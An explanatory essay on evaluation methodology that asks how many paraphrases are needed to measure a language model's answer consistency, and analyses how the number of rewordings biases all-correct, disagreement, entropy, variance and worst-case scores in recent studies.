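# How many rewordings are enough to measure a language model's consistency

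## What is measured when a model is tested on rewordings?

Large language models can give different answers to the same question when its wording changes. To measure this, evaluators write rewordings, or paraphrases, that ask for the same thing as the original question, give each one to the model and compare the answers. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on opinion questions with five rewordings each. One question was "Do you believe higher education should be provided at no cost to students?" Two of its rewordings were "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" and "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?"

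Suppose a model answers Yes to the first two wordings and No to the third. If all three mean the same thing, those answers are enough to show that the model is inconsistent. Three Yes answers would be much weaker evidence that it is consistent, because people could word the question in thousands of other ways that the evaluator hasn't tried.

Nobody can list every other way to word a question, but a consistency claim is still about them. Someone who deploys a model wants to know how it will respond to the wordings its users type, not just the few the evaluator tested. The target population of wordings is all the wordings the evaluator wants to make a claim about, together with their frequencies. The frequencies matter because a phrasing that one user in ten chooses should count for more than one that turns up once a year. The population also depends on the use, since clinicians will type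 abbreviations into a hospital tool, and the public will type misspellings and half-finished sentences into a chatbot.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of a mathematics benchmark, traces this problem to Clark, who described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in psycholinguistics in 1973. Researchers commit this fallacy when they treat the particular words or sentences in an experiment as everything they are studying, although they picked them from a much larger set. Their findings may not hold for other words or sentences in that set.

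Evaluators occasionally have a list of prompts to draw from. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality, drew ten prompts at random from a defined set of 125, but ten were too few to separate the effect of a particular wording from the effects of features it shared with other wordings. Results for those 125 prompts apply to what people type only to the extent that the prompts resemble it.

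In most studies, the sample of rewordings comes from a paraphrase generator, which is the person, model or rule set that writes them. The generator therefore determines which rewordings can be in the sample. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tested whether models attend to a person or animal in little danger before an object in greater danger. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, rewrite each question and told it to keep the two possible actions in their original order. A wording that reversed the order therefore could not appear in the test, though a user might easily write one. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, requested one rewording of each of ten types, such as spelling out abbreviations or turning clinical language into lay language. Every type was therefore requested equally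 often, regardless of how often clinicians write that way.

For a question with a right answer, the quantity behind all of this is the failure rate over wordings: the share of the target population of wordings on which the model answers wrongly. Let p(w) be the probability that a user chooses wording w, and let e(w) be 1 if the model gets that wording wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then, adding up over every wording,

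failure rate = Σ p(w) × e(w)

The evaluator observes e(w) only for the five or ten wordings that the generator supplied, never this sum. Many models also generate answers partly at random, so e(w) is a probability between 0 and 1, and a single answer is only a sample of the model's answers to that wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares relying on one answer per prompt to the error that Clark described.

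### Rewording the question or the template

A request to a model often combines a question with a shared template, an instruction that stays the same for every question. Alhetelah and Ahmad used a template that told the model to answer with exactly Yes, No or Neither, and they reworded only the questions.

Some evaluators reword the instruction and keep the questions the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two responses. It compared two equivalent versions of the judging instruction on ten questions, with 20 trials each. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was the same under both versions for eight of the ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for seven.

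People use "prompt sensitivity" for both rewording individual questions and rewording a template shared by all questions, but the two procedures sample different things. Two hundred questions with five rewordings each make a thousand rewordings, and an odd phrase in one of them affects only one question. A test with two templates samples only two wordings, however many questions the benchmark has, and an odd phrase in either template affects every question.

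In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) ask models to invent an alien creature and count, from 0 to 10, how many of its biological features differ in kind from those of Earth animals. The shared baseline prompt is "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." To check the influence of this wording, they wrote five rewordings by hand and collected ten responses to each from ten models.

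All ten models scored higher when the prompt began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", by 2.4 points on average. Qwen3.8, an Alibaba model, came third under that wording and ninth under one that began "Envision a creature found on an alien world". For each pair of wordings, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when two wordings put the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. One of the 15 pairs met their preset standard for stability, which required a correlation of at least 0.9 and scores that differed by no more than one point on average.

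Some of that may be noise, as they note, since ten responses per wording is not many. Some may also come from differences in meaning. "Organism" covers plants and microbes, which "creature" hardly does, so the first rewording arguably broadens the request slightly. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of paraphrases and factual errors, told its annotators to accept a paraphrase only if it left the key entities, relations and conditions unchanged, and I'm not confident that "organism" would pass.

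They advise later users to keep the exact baseline wording. This makes scores comparable, but it also makes them depend on a single sentence.

### Four claims

Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 99% of the target population of wordings and incorrectly on the rest. Its average score is 99%, but its score on the worst wording is zero, and it would be false to claim that no wording makes it fail. An evaluator who tries five wordings will probably see five correct answers.

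The average score over wordings is the easiest quantity to estimate. The evaluator needs wordings in roughly the proportions in which users produce them, but can miss most individual wordings because unusually easy and unusually hard ones tend to offset each other. This offsetting also means that an average can hide changes on individual questions. Li and colleagues counted the questions on which a model put the person or animal first in at least one of four responses. GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so on 105 of 262 questions (40.08%) with both the original wordings and the rewordings, though not necessarily on the same 105 questions. For this reason, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the average alongside the share of questions answered correctly under every wording.

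The spread between wordings is how far a model's score moves when the wording changes. Measuring it takes several wordings of the same question or template, because a single rewording gives only one difference, which may not be typical. It also takes repeated runs of each wording, or a model set to answer without randomness, because otherwise the evaluator will mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of the wording. In the *AlienBench* check, Mistral Large 4 averaged 6.62 across the six wordings and ranged from 5.16 to 7.97, though testing more wordings could widen that range.

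The score on the worst wording is harder to measure, because the evaluator wants the lowest score across all permitted wordings but has only the lowest among those tested. Mistral Large 4's lowest score, 5.16, came from the baseline prompt, and the data don't rule out a seventh wording that would score lower. To make a claim about the true worst case, an evaluator needs some reason to think the search reached it, such as a complete list of the permitted wordings or a mathematical bound on the score.

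An evaluator might also claim that no wording makes the model fail, meaning that the failure rate is exactly zero. One failure refutes this claim, but no number of successes on a sample can prove it when the population of wordings is open-ended. The evaluator can only conclude that the failure rate is probably below some figure. For a single question marked right or wrong, the claim is equivalent to a perfect worst-case score. The two differ for graded scores like *AlienBench*'s, which have a worst case but no definition of failure.

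Published percentages are easily mistaken for a different one of these measures. Alhetelah and Ahmad define their consistency rate as the share of a question's rewordings that receive the majority answer, averaged over questions. DeepSeek Reasoner scored about 91%, which does not mean that 91% of the questions got a stable answer. With five rewordings, one dissenting answer lowers a question's rate by 20 points, so up to 45% of the questions could contain a disagreement and the average would still be 91%. If every disagreement were instead a two-two-one split, the most even that three possible answers allow, about 15% of the questions would contain one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) counted questions directly, using the original and five paraphrases of each, and found that on average 15% to 30% of them drew more than one answer from a model.

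### Consistent and wrong

A consistent model can still be wrong. If a model answers "Sydney" to every wording of a question asking for the capital of Australia, its consistency is perfect and its failure rate is 100%.

Measures of consistency differ in how they treat a model that answers wrongly. Alkaeed and colleagues use two measures on multiple-choice medical questions. The first is the share of rewordings that change the model's answer. The second, which they call worst-case instability, is 1 if the model is right under some wordings of a question and wrong under others, and 0 otherwise. A model that picks the same wrong diagnosis every time gets 0 on both, the best possible score. A model that switches between wrong diagnoses gets 0 only on the second. Neither measure is much use to a hospital without the model's accuracy.

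Opinion questions have no answer key, so Alhetelah and Ahmad could measure only consistency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave its own most common answer about 90% of the time, but it matched each of the other four models on only 33% to 48% of prompts. Neither result shows whether Claude's answers were mistaken or well judged.

Their results also show that a model can look consistent just by giving the same answer most of the time. A model that says Yes to 95% of prompts will agree with itself on about 90% of pairs, even if its answers don't depend on the questions. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.665 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 0.307 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.312 for LLaMA 3 70B, although the latter two had high raw consistency.

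### How many rewordings evaluators use

Recent evaluations mostly use between one and ten rewordings, and five is a common choice. *Hallucination-R1* paired each question in its human check with five paraphrases. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models abandon a position when challenged, used a base version and two paraphrases of each of 90 items. The table lists four evaluations from 2026 and the reasons given for the number of rewordings in each.

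| Evaluation | What the evaluators reworded | Rewordings | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, October | 285 questions about urgent physical choices | 1 per question; 262 questions left after checks | None; they cite earlier work for the check itself |
| Alhetelah and Ahmad, March | 200 opinion questions | 5 per question | None |
| Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, November | 1 shared prompt | 5 | None |
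| Alkaeed and colleagues, May | 200 medical questions | 10 candidates per question; 1,761 of 2,000 kept | Follows Cao and colleagues, who built a benchmark with ten |

Studies differ as much in how they check rewordings as in how many they use. One of the two authors reviewed all 1,000 opinion rewordings and found that about 7% needed small corrections. Li and colleagues discarded a rewording if either of two judge models flagged it, then read 50 of the remaining ones themselves. Alkaeed and colleagues used automated filters and a licensed clinician.

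Some of the numbers are probably small because each added wording requires more model calls. In the *AlienBench* check, each one meant 100 more model responses and 300 more calls to the models that scored them. But none of the four studies bases its number of wordings on what its claim requires. One rewording per question can be reasonable for Li and colleagues, who test whether rewording shifts the average across 262 questions. They find no reliable shift in any of four models, but add that this does not show that arbitrary rewording has no effect. Alkaeed and colleagues test whether any rewording changes a model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The number of rewordings affects their score because each additional one is another chance to find a change.

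## In which direction do missed rewordings bias a consistency score?

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly on a tenth of the ways people word it. An evaluator who tries one wording, drawn at random, has a 90% chance of seeing a correct answer. A second wording has the same chance, so the model passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and every further wording multiplies the figure by 0.9 again. If p is the failure rate over wordings, the chance that the model passes n independent wordings is

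(1 − p)^n

For p = 0.1, the chance of seeing no errors is 59% with five wordings, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. An evaluator who tries five wordings will therefore usually see no errors on a question that the model gets wrong for one user in ten.

Missed rewordings tend to make a model look more consistent than it is, though the size of this bias depends on the score. Some scores aren't biased, and a few make the model look less consistent than it is.

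The formula assumes that the evaluator draws each wording independently from the target population. If a paraphrase generator writes five near copies of one sentence, they give the evaluator little more information than one would. The model will probably pass all five or fail all five, so the chance of a perfect record stays close to 90%.

### Easy and hard questions together

A benchmark contains questions with different failure rates. Suppose that a model never fails on 70% of the questions, fails on a tenth of the wordings of another 20%, and fails on four tenths of the wordings of the last 10%. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 94%, however many wordings the evaluator tries. The all-correct rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly under every wording tested, is

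0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9^n + 0.1 × 0.6^n

This gives 82.6% at n = 5, 77.0% at n = 10 and 70.8% at n = 30. If one team tested this model with five rewordings and another with ten, their results would differ by more than five points, and a reader could easily mistake that for a difference between two models.

The hardest questions are the first to stop being all-correct. Only 8% of them still are after five wordings, and fewer than 1% after ten. Nearly all of the later decline comes from the questions with a 10% failure rate. The all-correct rate then levels off at 70%, but only because the example assumes that the model never fails on the easy questions. If it failed on one in 10,000 of their wordings, the rate would fall to zero with enough wordings, but at n = 30 it would be 70.6% instead of 70.8%, a difference too small for an evaluator with thirty rewordings to detect.

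The formula has to use each question's separate failure rate. Using the average rate instead gives 0.94^5, or 73%, which is well below the true 82.6%. The average gives too low a result because most failures fall on a few questions and the other questions have no failures.

The same mistake is possible with repeated runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at a task. If an agent succeeds at a single task 75% of the time, it has about a 42% chance of three successes in a row. But if an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average is also 75%, and its expected pass^3 is 56%.

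The results of *Hallucination-R1*, which reworded questions that a model had answered correctly and counted how many the model then got wrong, clearly show clustering. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, GPT-5 failed on 4.50% of these questions with one rewording and failed at least once on 11.94% with five. If every question had the same 4.5% failure rate, the figure for five rewordings would have been about 20.6%.

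The number of rewordings can even change which of two models looks better. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, the results with the smaller of two paraphrase generators were:

| Model | Questions failed with one rewording | Questions failed at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.44% | 71.37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.93% | 46.35% |

With one rewording, Qwen2.5-3B looks slightly more robust than DeepSeek-V3, but with five, DeepSeek-V3 is ahead by 25 points. DeepSeek-V3's failures are more concentrated on the same questions. The comparison is imperfect because each model faced only the questions it had first answered correctly, 2,106 for Qwen and 3,413 for DeepSeek. The researchers had also trained the generator to write rewordings that cause errors, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But failures also accumulated when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the rewordings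 without this training. LLaMA-3.1-8B then failed on 34.01% of its TruthfulQA questions with one rewording and on 73.68% with five.

### Which scores depend on the number of wordings

Using only n wordings biases a score if the score's expected value with n wordings differs from its value over the whole target population. The table gives both values for the benchmark in the example above, assuming each question has only one possible wrong answer.

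| Score | 5 wordings | 10 wordings | 30 wordings | Whole population | Bias when n is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | None |
| Disagreement between distinct pairs | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | None |
| All-correct rate | 82.6% | 77.0% | 70.8% | 70.0% | Too high |
| Any-disagreement rate | 17.3% | 23.0% | 29.2% | 30.0% | Too low |
| Share of the commonest answer | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 94.0% | Too high |
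| Plug-in entropy, in bits | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.191 | Too low |
| Variance, dividing by n | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.042 | Too low |

All five of the biased scores make the model look more consistent than it is, but the size of the error varies a lot. At five wordings, the any-disagreement rate is little more than half its final value, while the share of the most common answer is only about one point off.

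**Average accuracy** has no bias because a wording's expected score is the same whether the evaluator tests it alone or with twenty others. Testing more wordings only makes the average more precise.

**Disagreement between distinct pairs** is the share of pairs of different wordings that receive different answers. For a question with two possible answers, its expected value is 2p(1 − p), or 18% when p = 0.1. Five wordings make ten pairs and ten wordings make 45, but each pair has the same chance of disagreeing, so this is the most convenient measure of inconsistency for comparing tests of different sizes.

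A single answer can change the all-correct and any-disagreement rates, and more wordings give that answer more chances to appear. The same is true of the "worst-case instability" of Alkaeed and colleagues, which equals 1 as soon as there is one right answer and one wrong answer. A worst-of-n score can only stay the same or fall as the evaluator adds wordings.

**The share of the most common answer** is too high because a small sample is often lopsided by chance. Suppose a model gives one answer to half of all wordings and a second answer to the other half, so the true share is 50%. Five wordings can't split evenly, so the most common answer gets at least 60% of them, and its average share is 69%. The average falls to 62% with ten wordings and 57% with thirty. Alhetelah and Ahmad's consistency rate is this type of score and uses five rewordings. The bias is largest for questions the model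 answers least consistently. For a question with a 10% failure rate, five wordings give an average share of 90.2%, close to the true 90%.

**Entropy** measures how widely the answers spread. It is zero if all wordings receive the same answer, and one bit if two answers are equally common. The formula is

H = −Σ q(a) × log q(a)

where q(a) is the share of wordings that receive answer a. The plug-in version uses the shares in the sample as though they were the true ones. Answers that the sample has missed then contribute nothing, and the result is too low on average. For a question that fails on a tenth of wordings, the true entropy is 0.47 bits, but the plug-in version averages 0.32 bits with five wordings.

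McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on real models in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They asked five open models the same question repeatedly, grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which is called the plug-in estimate. They approximated the true entropy with an estimate based on 100 answers and the probabilities the model assigned to them. The plug-in estimate was too low on average at the sample sizes researchers normally use, such as ten answers.

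They attribute the bias to kinds of answer that the sample missed. If the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, a sample of ten answers should miss at least one kind whenever there are more than four. They corrected for this by estimating how many kinds exist in total. With ten answers, the correction cut the mean squared error by about a third on HotpotQA, a general question set, and by more than half on BioASQ, a biomedical one. They used repeated runs of the same wording, but the bias arises in the same way when the answers come from different wordings.

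**Variance** is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. A sample's scores are closer to their own mean than to the population mean, so dividing by the number of wordings, n, gives only (n − 1)/n of the true variance on average. This estimate is 50% too low with two wordings and 20% too low with five. Dividing by n − 1 instead removes the bias.

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, stays slightly too low even when the divisor is n − 1, by about 6% for five normally distributed scores. *RoParQ* (2025) bases its consistency score on the standard deviation of accuracies across rewordings. Software packages differ in whether they divide by n or n − 1 by default, so anyone who reports such a score should give the divisor and the number of rewordings.

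### Scores that move the other way

The share of questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording rises with n, because each wording is another chance to succeed. This any-correct rate is therefore too low at small n. The all-correct rate falls as the evaluator adds wordings, so the gap between the two rates widens.

*Beyond Compression* (2026) combines the two rates. It tests mathematics problems with three paraphrases each and counts a paraphrase as solved if at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved all three paraphrases of 26% of the problems and at least one paraphrase of 53%. The "fragile" share is the difference between these rates divided by the second rate, or 51%. After post-training, the rates were 84% and 89%, and the fragile share was 6%.

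All of those figures use three paraphrases, so the comparison between stages is fair. They would not be comparable with a fragile share from a test that used ten paraphrases. In the mixed benchmark above, the same calculation gives the same model a fragile share of 13% with three wordings and 23% with ten.

The names "all-3" and "any-1" in *Beyond Compression* indicate what the rates require. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM Settings* (2024) likewise names the number of repeated runs in its "total agreement rate at N runs", written TARr@N for the raw text and TARa@N for the extracted answers. A score with n in its name measures the chance of full agreement in a test of that size, and as a measure of that chance it has no bias. It becomes biased when a reader takes it to describe all wordings, or compares it with a score from a different n without putting both on a common n.

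### Agreement falls as rewordings are added

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tracks the decline in consistency as rewordings are added. The study tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question. The researchers started with the original wording, added the paraphrases one by one, and plotted how many distinct answers each question had drawn so far.

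With only the original wording, every question has a single answer by definition. The share of single-answer questions fell steadily with each added paraphrase, to about 70% to 85% with all six wordings. At that point, between 1.6% and 4.8% of questions drew exactly three different answers, and fewer than 1% drew all four.

The single-answer share can only fall or stay level as paraphrases are added, because once a question has drawn two different answers, no later paraphrase can undo that. Good and bad paraphrases would therefore both produce a decline, and the lines in the researchers' plot can't appear in reverse order. The researchers nonetheless interpret the decline as a sign that paraphrasing increasingly confuses models, and also as a check on the paraphrases, suggesting that the lines might have been reversed if the paraphrases had changed the meaning of the questions.

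In their second, more informative test, they added the paraphrases in reverse order, from the fifth to the first, and got nearly the same plot. This suggests that the decline comes mainly from the number of paraphrases and not from one unusually difficult position in the list. Average accuracy across models was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. The single-answer share therefore fell with every addition even though the later paraphrases were no harder, as expected from the formula.

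Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. Adding more paraphrases wouldn't remove this difference, because it is between two kinds of wording.

### Small changes in accuracy, frequent changes in answers

In July 2026, Faghih and colleagues reported several of these scores for 13 models: four from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine open models from the Llama and Qwen families. None is a leading model now, so the relation between the scores is more interesting than their levels. The questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics.

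GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Some prompts told it to change the structure of the question, for example by reordering clauses, and others asked for a tone such as formal or casual. Each paraphrase then had to pass three filters:

- It had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts. This removed near copies.
- GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as a judge, had to find that the two questions asked for the same thing.
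- A separate model had to find that each question implied the other.

Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic pipeline on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The models answered without random sampling.

Average accuracy across wordings was close to accuracy on the original wording. The difference was usually between 0 and 5 points, and at most 7.3. Results on individual questions varied much more. The researchers count a question as a mismatch when the answer to its original wording differs from the majority answer across wordings. On the factual benchmarks, "answer" here means a grade of correct, incorrect or not attempted.

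Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA is the clearest case. It was right on 16.9% of questions both with the original wording and by majority vote, yet its mismatch rate was 23.12%. The flip rates show that on about 5.7% of questions the original wording produced a right answer and the majority vote did not, and on another 5.7% the reverse happened. The remaining mismatches, nearly 12% of questions, were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

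The highest any-disagreement rate in the paper's main results is 47.55%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K. The detailed results imply about 65% for the same model and benchmark, because the model is right on every wording of 22.2% of questions and on no wording of another 12.9%, which leaves 64.9% with a mixture. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure fits its other numbers better, although a separate table gives an all-correct rate of 46.1%, which conflicts with the 22.2%. The 47.55% figure is therefore best treated as uncertain.

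Faghih and colleagues call the difference between the any-correct and all-correct rates the "reliability gap". On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% across wordings, with 58.5% of questions right under every wording and 85.7% right under at least one. GPT-3.5 averaged 51.0%, with 29.8% right under every wording and 69.0% right under at least one. They interpret the any-correct rate as the knowledge that a model has but doesn't always retrieve. That may be right, but the gap also depends on how many wordings they tried.

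It is hard to establish how many paraphrases they tried, because they give an average only for GSM8K, where 8.44 per question survived the filters. The number also varied between questions, which affects the all-correct rate. If a model has a 10% chance of failing each wording of a question, it has a 66% chance of answering every wording correctly when there are four and a 28% chance when there are twelve. Questions that are hard to paraphrase will keep fewer wordings and so look more stable than they are.

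They did repeat part of the GSM8K analysis with stricter filters, which required a second model to agree that each paraphrase kept the meaning. This cut the average number of paraphrases to 4.37 with one judge and 7.30 with another, but mismatch rates hardly changed. GPT-3.5's rate, for example, was 12.70% with the original filter, 11.56% with the first judge and 12.77% with the second. They conclude that the number of paraphrases does not explain the instability they found.

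The conclusion is reasonable for mismatch rates, since a majority answer usually settles after a few votes. It doesn't apply to any-disagreement, for which they give no such comparison. If a question fails on 10% of wordings, the chance of at least one failure is about 59% with 8.44 wordings and 37% with 4.37.

Two of their additional scores have other problems. The first, the "IID-mismatch rate", is the chance that two randomly drawn wordings receive different labels. Their formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice, and a wording always agrees with itself, so with n wordings the result is only (n − 1)/n of what it should be. GSM8K questions had about 9.4 wordings each, including the original, so correcting this would raise the 0.23 reported for Qwen-3 0.6B to about 0.26.

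The other is an entropy score that they divide by the logarithm of the number of paraphrases. The number of possible labels doesn't grow with the number of paraphrases, so this division lowers the score as the test gets larger. A model that splits evenly between two answers would score 0.30 with ten paraphrases and 0.20 with thirty. A larger test would make the model look more consistent, the opposite of what happens with ordinary plug-in entropy.

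### Are the published rates lower bounds?

Faghih and colleagues say readers should treat their measurements as "conservative lower bounds" on instability, because a limited set of filtered paraphrases misses much of the variety in real questions. They add that the effects are likely to be at least as strong with real users. Whether such measurements are lower bounds depends on the score used.

Missed rewordings can only lower the any-disagreement rate. If two tested wordings of a question receive different answers, the full population of wordings also has a disagreement, because it contains both. Testing more wordings can therefore add questions to the count but can't remove any. This holds even if the paraphrases aren't typical or randomly chosen. By the same reasoning, the measured all-correct rate is an upper bound and the measured any-correct rate is a lower bound.

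The proof assumes that every rewording is valid and belongs to the target population. A rewording that changes the question can produce a different answer even if the model is consistent, which raises the measured inconsistency rate. A valid rewording that no user would write can also raise the rate, if the claim is about users. The bound covers only the questions in the test, and extending it to other questions adds sampling error.

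Even a correct lower bound may not be very informative. If the target population is open-ended, then for most questions some rare but valid wording probably changes the model's answer, and the true any-disagreement rate could be close to 100%. A lower bound of 47% would then be correct, but a user would learn little from it about how often the model's answers change.

Mismatch and flip rates come closer to that, but the proof doesn't hold for them. They depend on how often answers change, so they can fall when the evaluator adds wordings that the model handles well. One reason to expect this is that the word-overlap filter removed the paraphrases closest to the original, and people do sometimes ask a question in almost the same words as a benchmark.

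A test that omits near copies of the original wording can overstate how often a rewording changes the model's answer, even if every rewording in the test is valid. Suppose near copies make up 40% of real wordings and change the answer 2% of the time, while the other 60% change it 20% of the time. An evaluator who tests only the second group will report 20%, but the rate over all real wordings is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 20%, or 12.8%.

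Some evidence suggests that near copies are easier. *Hallucination-R1* tested Qwen3-8B on SimpleQuestions items reworded by several generators, each of which wrote eight rewordings per question. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 24.53% on its own rewordings, which tended to stay close to the original, compared with 21.59% and 22.20% on more varied ones from DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The all-correct rate differed more, at 10.84% compared with 5.72% and 6.33%. However, part of the advantage may come from the model's familiarity with its own phrasing.

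The missed wordings could just as well be harder, because filters for clean, equivalent questions exclude most of the untidy messages that real users send. Faghih and colleagues may be right that their rates would rise in real use, but showing this would require a sample of those messages.

The majority vote can also bias the score, even when the wordings are perfectly representative. Suppose a model gives one answer to 60% of all wordings of a question and another answer to the other 40%, and the original is no different from any other wording. If the majority is taken over all wordings, the original's answer would differ from it 40% of the time. The expected mismatch rate is 46% if the majority is taken over five other wordings, but 30% if the original is one of the five, because its own answer then counts toward the majority. Faghih and colleagues take the majority over all versions of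 a question, including the original, so this effect probably makes their mismatch rates somewhat too low, while removing near copies probably makes them too high. Their data don't show which effect is larger.

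## Does a worst-case score settle after ten rewordings?

Alkaeed and colleagues used ten rewordings per question because an earlier benchmark had. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced that benchmark in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They measured how far a model's lowest score fell as they added wordings, saw the fall slow down and concluded that ten were enough. But the fall would slow down for any eleven scores, and their own figures suggest that the lowest score would have fallen further with more wordings.

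### The experiment behind the number ten

The benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, contains 100 requests of the kind people send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of each, and people reviewed every one, revising it where necessary so that it kept the meaning and read like something a person would write. Counting the original, each request has eleven wordings. Turning one wording of a request into another takes word changes equal to about 72% of their average length, so they aren't near copies.

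Requests like these have no answer key, so the score is a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response with one of its own and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. A score of 50 means GPT-4 Turbo rates the two as equally good.

Cao and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and six open models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral families. All seven are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The worst score, which averages the lowest result for each request, ranged from 4.22 to 9.38. The best score, which averages the highest result for each request, ranged from 36.60 to 62.38.

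One request was to judge from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. Llama-2-7B answered that it probably was, and scored 99. When the request was reworded as "Examine the email topic to ascertain if it should be categorized as spam", the model gave the opposite answer and scored 0.05.

To choose the number of rewordings, they used Llama-2-70B-chat's results on every subset of the eleven wordings. They found the lowest and highest score in each subset, then averaged the lows and the highs separately over all subsets of the same size. The table gives some of their results and adds two columns calculated from them.

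| Wordings | Worst score | Drop from the last wording added | Drop × number of wordings | Best score | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | – | – | 29.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 8.17 | 16.34 | 37.34 | 16.33 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 1.45 | 7.25 | 47.55 | 33.60 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 0.76 | 6.08 | 52.18 | 40.99 |
| 9 | 10.53 | 0.66 | 5.94 | 53.23 | 42.70 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 54.11 | 44.18 |
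| 11 | 9.38 | 0.55 | 6.05 | 54.86 | 45.48 |

Adding a second wording lowers the worst score by more than eight points, while adding an eleventh lowers it by about half a point. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the other models they tested and describe the scores as converging quickly.

### Why the curve flattens

A random selection of ten of the eleven wordings has a 1 in 11 chance of leaving out the worst. The lowest score is then that of the second-worst wording; otherwise it is unchanged. Going from ten wordings to eleven therefore lowers the average worst-case score by one eleventh of the average gap between the two worst wordings. That drop is 0.55, so the gap is 11 × 0.55, or about 6 points. The worst wording of a request scored 9.4 on average, so the second worst scored about 15.4.

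By the same reasoning, for any n, the drop caused by the nth wording equals the average gap between the two lowest scores in a random set of n, divided by n. The drops can therefore shrink because the lowest scores are getting closer together, which would suggest that they are approaching a limit, or only because n is growing.

The fourth column of the table separates the two, because multiplying the drop by n gives the gap. The gap shrinks from 16 points with two wordings to 7 with five, but it stays at about 6 from eight wordings to eleven, so over that last range the curve flattens only because of the division by n. The best score does show some real slowing, since its gap falls from 9.9 points with eight wordings to 8.3 with eleven.

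Any set of scores would produce a flattening curve. If eleven wordings had scores evenly spaced from 30 to 80, the worst score would average 55 with one wording, 35 with five and 30.5 with ten. The curve would look settled by then, but a twelfth wording could still score 5.

If a twelfth wording came from the same source as the others, it would have a one in twelve chance of being the worst so far for each request, so about eight of the 100 requests would get a new lowest score. With the gap still near 6, those eight scores would fall by about six points on average, and a few could collapse as the spam request did. The benchmark's overall worst score would fall by only half a point, but further wordings would keep lowering it. If the gap stayed the same, 22 wordings would bring the score down to about 5.3, which is four points below its value at eleven. The fall between five wordings and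 ten was just as large.

The gap must eventually shrink below 6, because otherwise the score would drop below zero at a little over fifty wordings. The data end before the gap starts to shrink.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) shows a similar curve, though for an old code-writing model, CodeGen-16B. It tracks the worst result over one to ten altered versions of each programming task and recommends five as a balance between computation and the strength of the test. That is a reasonable way to set a budget, but it doesn't show that five versions reach the worst case. Some kinds of change, such as rewriting a task's plain-language description, kept benefiting more from extra versions because there are more ways to make them. So a number that is enough for swapping synonyms may be too small for free rewording.

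### Estimating the floor

Subtracting the gap between the two lowest scores from the lowest score also gives a rough estimate of the floor. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this is 9.38 − (15.43 − 9.38), or about 3.3.

This works if scores are spread evenly above some lower limit. Random draws then divide the range into gaps of equal average length, so the lowest score is, on average, as far from the limit as it is from the second-lowest score.

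The method also assumes that the evaluator drew the wordings independently from the target population. This is doubtful here because GPT-4 wrote all ten rewordings of a request in a single reply, so it could avoid or imitate the ones it had already written. The method can also produce an impossible estimate for a single request, such as −6 when the two lowest scores are 1 and 8.

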